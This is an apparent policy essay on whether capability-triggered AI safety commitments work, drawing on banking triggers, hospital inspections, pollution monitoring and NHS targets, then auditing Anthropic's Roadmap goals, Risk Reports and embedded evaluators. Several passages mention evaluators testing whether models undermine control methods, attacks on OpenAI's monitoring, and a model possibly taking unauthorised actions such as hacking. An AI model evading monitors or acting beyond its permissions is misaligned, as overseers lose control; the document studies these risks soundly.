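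One of their examples is the chemical company Du Pont, which spent more on maintenance than the leading firms in its industry but kept its plants running less of the time. Its mechanics were so busy repairing breakdowns that they had little time to prevent new ones. Since a company can spend heavily on maintenance and still neglect prevention, an AI company's total spending on safety is weak evidence of whether it has fallen into the trap.

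Repenning and Sterman's cases show how the trap works, but not how common it is or how much a given deadline contributes to it. Any hard target can lead to the trap, including a sales target. A capability threshold can also protect preventive work if the safeguard it requires is itself preventive, as anti-theft controls are. The risk is greatest for preventive work that supports many safeguards but isn't part of any one of them, such as maintaining test environments. In 2026, Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month to check them, accepting the kind of temporary loss that Repenning and Sterman say is needed to get out of the trap.

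### Hurried testing at AI companies

Anthropic's original policy set a recurring deadline by requiring evaluations every three months. When Anthropic halved their frequency in October 2024, it wrote that the old schedule had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

Suppose a full round of testing takes a team six weeks. Four rounds a year would take 24 weeks, nearly half the team's time, while two would take 12. With two rounds, the team could spend the 12 weeks it saved designing harder tests, but no deadline would require it to. The case closely fits the research on prevention, except that Anthropic noticed the problem and changed the target.

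It is one company's account of its own reasons, and less frequent testing is also convenient for a company that wants to release models quickly. The deadline was a calendar date, not a capability threshold. If regular evaluations can crowd out better methods, a Risk Report due every three to six months could do the same, particularly if staff have to spend most of that time collecting material for the next one.

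In *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024), the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date. Staff said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. The company replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

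The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that staff and outside testers had only days to evaluate some new models, compared with months previously. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Its reply is plausible for automated tests, which can put far more questions to a model in a day than people could in a week. Automation helps less with studies that depend on human volunteers, or when a tester needs time to work out why a model behaved strangely. Neither newspaper showed that the hurried tests had missed a dangerous ability. Outsiders can see that a model came out on time, but a poor evaluation may go unnoticed for months, or never be noticed. Cohen and colleagues describe a similar problem in drug approval, where everyone can count the approvals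 but the harm from a bad one may take years to appear.

A capability-triggered commitment is supposed to prevent this by delaying the launch until the safety work is done. It works only if managers are willing to move the launch date. If they treat the date as fixed, the testers get whatever time is left, and the commitment adds one more task to a busy week.

Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies for rushed drug approvals that an AI company could adapt: limiting how many decisions reviewers make in a busy month, and reviewing rushed decisions again before they take effect. For example, someone who is not responsible for a model's launch could recheck any evaluation that testers finished in the last few days before it. This would take little effort for most models, and the company could find mistakes while it could still hold the model back.

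### A deadline without a date

Carpenter and colleagues define a deadline as a target time combined with a penalty for missing it. A capability-triggered commitment has no target time, but it does have a penalty, since the company has to hold the model back. Anthropic's dated goals have target times and only a mild penalty. Most of the research concerns deadlines with both, so it doesn't fit either arrangement exactly.

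A sensible company should start earlier if it doesn't know when it will need a safeguard. If the safeguard takes nine months to build and the company needs it in exactly twelve, it can wait three months and still finish on time. But if a model is equally likely to reach the threshold in any of the next twelve months, a company that starts today has only a 25% chance of finishing in time. Each month of waiting reduces that chance by about eight percentage points, and after three months it is zero.

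It is much less certain whether people behave this way. Gersick's teams changed direction because they knew when half their time had gone, and the students in the urgency experiment responded to an offer that was visibly about to expire. A threshold at an unknown date has no known midpoint and no visible expiry. People may respond to it as they did to the New Zealand survey with no deadline, which they answered promptly, or as students did to the questionnaire with no deadline, which most never returned. A company could set dated checkpoints for the safeguard, though these would probably bring some of the rushing that deadlines cause.

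More importantly, an AI company controls the date of its deadline. An FDA reviewer could not postpone a deadline by deciding that an application had not arrived. An AI company can postpone its own by slowing down training or by deciding that a model has not reached the threshold. Both give the safety team more time, but only slowing down training reduces the danger. A company under commercial pressure will find the second option cheaper, so the rushed decision to worry about may be the judgement that no safeguard is due yet.

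For this reason, the findings on quality probably apply to capability thresholds more strongly than the findings on effort do. Drug reviewers had to decide by a set date and tended to approve. Karnofsky described similar pressure at Anthropic to judge that models were below a threshold and that safeguards were on track.

None of these studies covers a deadline that arrives at an unknown time and that the people doing the work can partly move. A laboratory experiment could test this fairly easily. Researchers could pay teams to improve a product and require a safety feature once the product reached a certain level of performance. Some teams would know in advance when the feature was due, while others would have to watch their own progress. Half the teams in each group would judge for themselves whether they had reached the level, and an outsider would judge for the other half. The researchers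 could then compare when the teams started on the feature, how well it worked, and how often they said they didn't need it yet.

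## Triggers and steady oversight in other regulated industries

Since 1991, US federal law has required regulators to take set measures when a bank's capital falls below stated levels. Capital is the value of what a bank owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before they reach depositors. This rule, called prompt corrective action, closely resembles a capability-triggered commitment because both have a measured quantity, a threshold and a required response. An AI company, however, has some power to move its own deadlines, which a bank short of capital lacks. Prompt corrective action also has a record of more than thirty years.

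### Why Congress gave bank regulators triggers

Before 1991, regulators had wide discretion over how to deal with a weak bank. In *Bank Supervision* (1991), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 72 banks that had trouble meeting minimum capital standards. Regulators preferred to work with these banks informally. In about half the cases, their efforts did not raise the bank's capital or correct the causes of its problems.

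GAO thought regulators could and should have acted more forcefully in 37 of the 72 cases. It found that they had focused on low capital and paid too little attention to the practices that caused it. It recommended a "tripwire system" that would force regulators to act on specific unsafe practices.

Congress tied the automatic measures to capital instead. GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007) explains that Congress also told regulators to write safety standards on other matters, but that these gave them more discretion over what to do. The table gives the main thresholds. Each percentage is a bank's capital as a share of its assets, weighted by risk, except in the last row, which uses a stricter measure of capital as a share of total assets.

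| Category | Capital | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to 10% | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | 6% to 8% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and its growth is limited |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Regulators must also take stronger steps, such as making the bank sell shares or replace directors |
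| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | Regulators must normally take over the bank within 90 days |

### Capital fell too late

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first severe test of the rule. In *Bank Regulation* (2011), GAO counted more than 300 bank failures since the crisis began, at an estimated cost of almost $60 billion to the deposit insurance fund. The trade newspaper American Banker summarised GAO as concluding that the triggers had done little to save troubled banks or contain the cost.

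A 2011 review by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General concluded that regulators had applied the rule appropriately, but that the rule's reliance on capital and the suddenness of the downturn had limited its effect.

Capital is a lagging indicator because a bank may not record a loss until long after the loan has gone bad. For example, a bank might have $100 million of loans and $12 million of capital. In January, a property slump makes it likely that borrowers will never repay $6 million. They keep up their payments until the autumn, and the bank records the loss in November. Its capital ratio then drops from 12% to about 6.4%, which takes it from the best category to undercapitalised in one step. An examiner who checked how much the bank had lent to property developers could have seen the problem in January.

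The triggers did not give regulators the early warning that Congress had wanted, but they may still have been useful. Some banks may have raised capital early to stay above a threshold, and a count of failures would not include those banks.

GAO recommended in 2011 that regulators consider adding triggers based on something other than capital. The regulators considered the idea but did not adopt it, according to regreport.info's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023).

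### How Silicon Valley Bank outgrew its supervision

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let it leave most of those losses out of its capital ratios. On March 9, 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank failed two days later. GAO found that both banks' capital measures were strong in 2022, so prompt corrective action gave no warning. It reported that the two failures cost the insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion.

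SVB was also subject to a second set of thresholds, based on size. Before 2018, the Federal Reserve's stricter standards for large banks began at $50 billion in assets. A law that year raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how much to require of banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. SVB grew from about $71 billion at the end of 2019 to more than $210 billion two years later.

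The Federal Reserve's own review found that tailoring rules to bank size had lowered the capital and liquidity requirements for Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). Stricter requirements might not have saved the bank, but they would probably have made it more resilient, according to passages quoted in regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). SVB passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, but some of the requirements that followed had long transition periods. Its first stress test, an estimate of how it would cope with a severe downturn, was not due until 2024.

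Supervisors also acted late. GAO found that regulators had identified many concerns at SVB and Signature as early as 2018 but had not issued any enforcement actions, which would have required the banks to fix the problems. The Federal Reserve's San Francisco branch rated SVB satisfactory until the bank received its first rating as a large bank in 2022. According to the GAO findings reproduced by beSpacific, a legal research site, the branch downgraded SVB in June and began working on an enforcement action in August, but had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later.

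The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed SVB's managers and board, but also its own supervisors. The supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and when they did find weaknesses, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. When it failed, SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks.

The review also said that a change in supervisory policy had made supervision less effective, partly by lowering standards. Such an effect is harder to establish than a missed deadline. The blogger bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called such conclusions the review's most interesting but also its most nebulous.

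The SVB case therefore does not support relying on either approach alone. The danger did not set off the capital trigger, and supervisors who could have acted without a trigger saw much of the danger but hesitated. GAO had criticised similar hesitation in 1991, before the triggers existed.

GAO proposes triggers that would make supervisors act on what they already know. These could be based on poor management, concentrated lending or exposure to interest rates. GAO also asked the Federal Reserve to write clearer rules, with measurable criteria, for when a concern must lead to stronger action. The Federal Reserve agreed, but GAO later reported that it had not yet made the change.

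### Examiners who work inside the bank

US regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks all year. The examiners can read internal reports, question staff and follow a problem month to month, so they don't have to wait for a capital ratio to fall. They can also notice that a bank has promised the same fix three times, which an annual visitor might miss.

Constant access has weaknesses. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its London office in 2012, even though regulators had dozens of examiners stationed at the bank. Examiners who spend years with the same managers may also come to see risks as the managers do, so regulators have reason to rotate examiners.

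These examples can't show how much safer resident examiners make a bank. But the SVB case suggests that access does little good if examiners lack a clear rule for acting on their findings. The same could be true of the outside evaluators who now work inside some AI companies.

### Hospital deaths during inspection weeks

Most organisations see an inspector only occasionally, and their behaviour may change while the inspector is there. US hospitals receive unannounced accreditation inspections every 18 to 36 months. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena (2017) used these visits to study whether patients fare better during inspections. They compared older Americans admitted to 1,984 hospitals during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before or after, using data from 2008 to 2012.

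Among patients admitted in ordinary weeks, 7.21% died within 30 days, compared with 7.03% of those admitted during inspections. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the estimated gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about 12 deaths per 10,000 patients. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the true effect could be very small. At major teaching hospitals, the risk of death was almost 6% lower in relative terms during inspections. Healthcare Dive reported that those hospitals might prevent 3,600 deaths if they kept up the same vigilance all year.

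The improvement faded soon after the inspectors left. It also did not seem to come from the things inspectors check. In *Under Scrutiny*, Miller reports no difference in hospital-acquired infections, which better hand-washing might have reduced, or in several other safety measures. The researchers suspect that staff paid closer attention to their patients, but could not observe this directly.

The result suggests that occasional inspections can improve work without making the improvement last. Staff may be unable to maintain the concentration of an inspection week for a whole year, so the result doesn't show that they were lazy the rest of the time. Every hospital in the study was subject to inspection, so it doesn't measure the long-run effect of accreditation. A review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, counted 15 studies that found accreditation had a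 positive effect on patients' outcomes and none that found an overall negative one. However, better hospitals may also find it easier to meet accreditation standards.

### Cleaner air one day in six

To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure particle pollution only one day in six, and it publishes the schedule before the year begins. Polluters and local officials therefore often know exactly when a site will measure the air, unlike the hospital staff, who did not know when inspectors would arrive.

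*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 sites that were monitored once every six days. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Ordinary weekly patterns can't explain the difference, because the six-day cycle shifts through the days of the week.

Zou found no such gap near sites that measured the air every day, or near more than 800 monitors that followed the six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When the EPA closed a monitor, pollution rose on the days it used to measure, so the gap around it disappeared. People had apparently been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than shifting it to other days.

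The average gap was small, but it exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the level of the annual standard, and it was close to zero when the air had recently been good. So the temporary effort came mainly when a county risked breaking the rules, which can lead to tighter limits on factories and the loss of highway money.

Local governments may have helped to coordinate it. On days when monitors were running, they were about 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to drive less and save energy. A later study, *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021), tested more than 1,300 monitors for signs that officials had switched them off strategically, and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

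More frequent measurement seems to help. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been due to chance, although Zou found signs that officials or polluters could still exploit that schedule in some places. Measuring daily cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for measuring one day in six. The extra $20,000 is a modest price for removing the incentive to clean the air only on selected days.

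### Inspections that reduced injuries

The effects of inspections don't always fade. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not chosen.

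Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1% to 17.7%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' safety logs, because inspectors often get firms to keep better logs, which can make it look as if injuries have risen. They found no sign that inspections harmed sales, employment or the firms' chances of survival.

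In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said there was evidence that the reduction in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. One likely reason is that inspectors can make a firm fix a hazard, for example by putting a guard on a machine, and the guard stays in place after they leave. In hospitals, much of the benefit seems to have come from extra attention, which staff have to keep up every day.

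The agency chose firms to inspect at random, but the researchers did not have the full list it had drawn from, so they had to find their own matching firms for comparison. For this reason, the US Department of Labor rated the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as moderate.

A larger study of federal inspections, covering 13,251 of the country's more hazardous workplaces, had a proper control group. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded it, reports that being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years. The estimate was 4% for the workplaces that inspectors actually visited. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

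Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that each inspection under the federal programme prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. These figures may be too low, because inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces in the control group within three years. The researchers also calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where an inspection was likely to help most.

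All the firms in these studies already had a legal duty to protect their workers, as British employers do under the "as low as reasonably practicable" rule. Only some were inspected, and injuries fell further at those firms. This is good evidence that a standing duty works better when someone checks compliance.

### The four-hour target in emergency care

English hospitals provide the best-documented case of a single target changing how people work. From 2004, the government required them to treat and then admit, transfer or discharge 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. It lowered the figure to 95% in 2010. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results. By 2011, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from an average patient.

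In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) studied how long patients stayed. Departures clustered just before the four-hour target, as drug approvals did before a deadline. The researchers compared this pattern with an estimate of what it would have been without the target, and found that the target shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes on average.

Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients to the hospital, apparently in some cases only to meet the four-hour target. These extra admissions raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5%. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among affected patients. The death rate within a year fell less, from 9% to 8.7%, but IFS's *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* estimates that this meant 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13 alone, because so many people use emergency departments.

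Gruber and colleagues compared groups that the target affected differently, and their results suggest that faster care, rather than extra admissions, saved these patients. The target cut waiting times by different amounts for patients with more and less severe conditions, and its effect on their mortality also differed, although their admissions changed by similar amounts. The target's effect on admissions varied with how crowded the wards were, but its effects on waiting times and mortality hardly changed.

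The main weakness is that England introduced the target everywhere at once, so no hospitals were without it. The result depends on the estimated pattern and on the assumption that doctors did not choose particular patients to hurry through. The researchers tested that assumption against patients' recorded characteristics and found little difference.

### How hospitals gamed their targets

The emergency target was one of many. In the early 2000s, the government gave each health organisation in England a public star rating, based on a few key targets and a wider set of measures. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) describe what organisations did to meet these targets. They use "gaming" to mean meeting a target in a way that defeats its purpose, or letting performance slip where no target applies.

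Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. To meet a separate target of finding emergency patients a bed within 12 hours, some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. A third of ambulance services "corrected" their response times to bring them under eight minutes.

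Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had. Patients may misremember how long they waited, so the gap isn't an exact measure of cheating. It is still too large to ignore, especially because nobody systematically audited the hospitals' figures.

The worst case was a large hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. This is the clearest example in these studies of the neglect that critics fear from capability thresholds.

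Researchers disagree about how common such harm was. Kelman and Friedman's *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* examined all 155 English hospital trusts from 2003 to 2006 and found dramatic reductions in emergency waiting times and no evidence of the side effects that critics had predicted. According to OHE, a health economics institute, research by Graham Cookson found that English waiting-time targets shortened waits but made other measures worse, including how often patients had to return to hospital.

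The life-saving effect and the gaming can both be real. Gruber and colleagues used official death records, which a hospital can't improve by keeping patients waiting in ambulances. But they studied emergency patients, so their result can't rule out harm in an eye clinic elsewhere in the hospital.

The star ratings also suggest that public embarrassment can help get targets met. Every UK country had a target for ambulances to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that England, the only country to make the target part of a public ranking, was also the only one to meet it. Some English services had altered their recorded response times, so the figures overstated England's success.

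### Which findings apply to AI companies

None of these studies directly compares triggers with standing duties. Banks face both at once, the workplace studies compare inspected and uninspected firms under the same duty, and the emergency-care study compares what happened under a target with an estimate of what would have happened without it. These studies can't show which approach would make an AI company safer, but they show several ways oversight succeeds or fails.

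| What happened | Where | Does it apply to AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
| The indicator moved too late | Banking | Partly |
| People made more effort when observed | Hospital inspections, air pollution | Yes for daily vigilance, less for safeguards that take months to build |
| Effort shifted towards what was measured | English health targets | Yes |
| Safety really improved | Workplaces, emergency care | Probably for ordinary security, less clearly for new kinds of risk |

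A capability threshold can trigger action earlier than a capital ratio, because a bank's capital falls only after it has lost money, while a company can test a model's abilities before the model has hurt anyone. But SVB failed because of a risk that its capital ratio did not reflect, and capability thresholds can likewise miss dangers, such as weak test environments.

AI companies could borrow GAO's idea of triggers based on poor management. For example, a company could promise to suspend hacking tests if a serious security warning stays open for more than 30 days. This trigger would depend on how well the company does its routine work, regardless of what its models can do, and an outsider could use dated records to check whether it had been met.

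The hospital and pollution studies are most relevant to work that people can intensify for a week, such as reading AI agents' logs or responding to alerts. They are less relevant to the design of a data centre, which a company can't rebuild for an inspection. A company can record what its agents do every day at far lower cost than a hospital could watch every doctor. Zou's results support constant records of this kind over checks on dates the company knows in advance. Surprise visits alone may not be enough, since the hospital inspections were unannounced and the improvement still faded.

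AI companies may find gaming easier than English hospitals did, because they can revise their own thresholds and goals. A hospital could stretch the definition of a bed, but it could not rewrite the four-hour target. But hospital managers could lose their jobs for missing a target, which gave them a strong reason to cheat. Missing a voluntary dated goal carries a milder penalty, so people have less reason either to game it or to meet it.

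The workplace inspections worked under favourable conditions, because inspectors could recognise a dangerous machine and had the legal power to make a firm repair it. An inspector at an AI company would be in a similar position when looking for unpatched servers or unnecessary access to model weights, but not when judging safeguards against models escaping human control, because there is still no established standard for them.

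It would also be hard to tell whether inspections of AI companies were working. Workplace injuries are common, yet researchers needed more than 800 firms to detect a 9% reduction in California, and the result of a study of 13,251 workplaces narrowly missed statistical significance. There are far fewer AI companies to compare, and catastrophes are too rare to show whether inspections work. Inspectors would have to track more frequent events, such as how long security flaws stay open or how often monitoring fails. They would need to collect those figures themselves rather than rely on the companies, since English hospitals mostly supplied the data behind their own ratings.

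## Have AI companies kept duties that no threshold enforces?

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. No capability threshold or product release depended on this promise, so it tests whether a company will do costly safety work when nothing forces it to.

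OpenAI apparently did not keep the promise. Fortune reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) that the team never received anything close to 20%. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told the magazine that managers had repeatedly turned down requests for more chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he left in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI broke up the team that month, less than a year after announcing it.

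It was never clear how much computing power OpenAI had promised the team. If OpenAI had secured 1,000 chips by July 2023, the promise could have meant lending the team 200 of them for four years, or 800 chip-years in total. It could also have meant 20% of one year's use, or 200 chip-years, spread over the four years. OpenAI published no running total, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping the promise on either reading until employees began to leave and talk.

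### Anthropic's Roadmap, goal by goal

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap provides a much fuller record. The company logs every change to its dated goals and keeps the old wording in an archive, *Previous goals*. By October 19, 2026, it had closed seven goals, counting its two experimental security projects separately. Dates below are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| Goal | Set | First target date | Result | Changes on the way |
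|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start experimental security projects | February 19 | April 1 | Done by April 2 | None |
| Write an internal report on keeping customers' data | February 19 | April 1 | Done March 29 | None |
| Publish policy proposals | February 19 | July 1 | Counted as done by July 8 | None |
| Study how the company could work under extreme security | April 2 | May 15 | Mostly done by September 30 | Postponed by four and a half months |
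| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | April 2 | September 30 | Done by September 30 | Renamed, with a broader aim |
| Automate the search for jailbreaks | February 19 | January 1, 2027 | Done October 6 | None |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | February 19 | October 1 | Partly done, retired October 19 | One duty narrowed in July |

The first goals were easy. In April, Anthropic only had to choose some projects and finish an internal report, and it had said it was highly confident of doing both. The policy goal appears a week late in the log, but Quartz had already described Anthropic's proposed framework in June, so the work was probably on time. Anthropic decided that the framework was ambitious enough to meet the goal.

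The jailbreak goal required research, and Anthropic was only moderately confident of reaching it. The company built an automated system to match the participants in its public bounty programme, and compared its results with submissions to bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11. The comparison paired each of eight questions about biological weapons with three generations of filters, for a total of 24 pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

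This is a strong result, nearly three months early, though the test was slightly narrower than the goal. The goal also covered chemical weapons and concerned the participants' collective ability. A hundred people may each find a different weakness, so a system that beats the best single submission on each question could still miss some of them. Anthropic plans to publish a fuller account, which should show how varied the system's findings were.

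Both security projects changed. Anthropic postponed the study of extreme security and left out the physical controls it was supposed to simulate. The study seems to have been useful anyway. In May, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The other project produced a working prototype, and Anthropic now signs all the output its models produce internally. It dropped the word "provable" from the project's name because it thought there were several ways to get the same assurance. That change may be sensible, but it also makes it easier to claim success.

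Anthropic did worst on its goal about Claude's constitution, the public document that describes how Claude should behave. It had promised to update the public version within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July it changed the deadline to 90 days after deploying a model trained on the new text, and called the change a clarification. If the company rewrote the document on January 1 and deployed a model trained on it on June 1, the new text would be due by August 30 instead of April 1.

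Anthropic also meant to check a representative sample of its training data against the constitution. It did so at first, then stopped the routine checks because they found nothing that other reviews had missed. The checks may have been redundant, or too weak to detect problems. Planting flawed examples in the data would help to tell which. Anthropic also conceded that it had not tested its arguments about alignment as extensively as it had intended.

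Anthropic retired this goal 18 days after its target date, with some of the work unfinished. Of all the changes in the log, this one comes closest to breaking Anthropic's rule against weakening goals it fails to reach.

### Risk Reports came out on time

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in late February 2026 and its second on August 14, narrowly meeting its schedule of one every three to six months. The second is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A third is due by about February 2027. There is only one interval to judge so far, but Anthropic has also been fairly punctual with an earlier recurring duty. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late. It also admitted a worse problem, that some of the tests had lacked basic techniques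 for drawing out what a model can do.

The first Risk Report was also on time, but in May, about ten weeks after it appeared, METR found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Besides the small sample and the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey, METR objected to how the survey framed its questions and how few answer choices it offered. METR's own research had shown that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. After Anthropic proposed changes to the section, METR updated its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and reached the same verdict.

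METR accepted, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. If the risk had been high, the review would have come too late to affect the release, and METR had no power to reverse it. Still, METR assessed the company's work publicly, which gives the people who write the next report a reason to do better.

Anthropic's August report was more candid than its critics expected. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors for eleven months, and it gave a less reassuring assessment of its own safety than in February. Contractors are easier to keep track of than the public, but a gap that long suggests a safeguard can lapse where nobody is checking, even after a threshold has required the company to build it.

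Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports but says he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed alarming things it could have withheld. Readers still have to trust that Anthropic is not leaving out the worst. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to demand an outside review of the August report, but METR reviewed two parts of it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

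Until the autumn, outside reviewers worked mostly from what a company chose to send them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* with access only to the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or stopped them from publishing it, but did neither.

Anthropic now offers outside evaluators better terms. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six people from METR would get access similar to an employee's, including company hardware and desks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's work, with less access and more limited rights to publish.

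Better access has led to more redaction, since reviewers who see little secret material write reports with little to redact. Anthropic cut nothing from the October review, but it cut most of the key evidence from METR's November study of the company's research pace. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly where evidence is missing, though not what it was.

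OpenAI's programme is newer and narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site checking whether OpenAI's tests catch behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six people spent four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Apollo Research regards its right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential.

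The programme also tests whether OpenAI will keep a promise that no threshold enforces. On September 12, its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic and give evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of that pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and thinks the four assessors were good choices, but agrees that it does not meet the pledge. He hopes it will lead to something stronger. OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting a different commitment, which it made in an accord with the White House.

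Outside evaluators can find problems that a company's staff have missed. According to METR's *Updates*, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. But giving outsiders deep access also gives thieves more targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

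Unlike bank examiners, these evaluators cannot order a company to do anything. Their influence depends on publicity and on the company's wish to keep working with them.

### Duties with legal force

Some duties in California's SB 53 apply at all times. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act will add a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. The European Union's Code of Practice asks companies to keep assessing a model's risks throughout its life and to report serious incidents. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is mandatory.

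In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that initially included little about timing. Reuters then reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

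| Source of the duty | In force on December 5, 2026? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, it starts on January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, which the code helps companies follow | Yes, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
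| White House accord | Signed, but its first dates have not arrived | No legal penalty |

A single Californian fine of $1 million would hardly trouble a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, which earns that much in about ten and a half minutes, but a fine of 3% of its turnover would be $1.5 billion, or eleven days' revenue. Publicity may matter more than the money in California, as it does for a voluntary promise, but an attorney general can demand documents that a journalist can't.

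SB 53 also lets the state penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, though the company still writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons. The threat of penalties may also discourage companies from promising much. Anthropic describes its Roadmap goals as non-binding, so missing one probably breaks no law. Most of these duties are to assess and report risks, so a company can carry them all out on time and still have inadequate safeguards.

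### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced delays to the release of new frontier models and to Anthropic staff's use of one model. According to Johnson, the worry was that criminals might misuse such a model or that it might take unauthorised actions such as hacking.

Reports differ on what Anthropic's six-week delay applied to. Johnson describes a delay to the newest model, while Lotz describes a postponed training run. Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company will also try waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to help train later ones.

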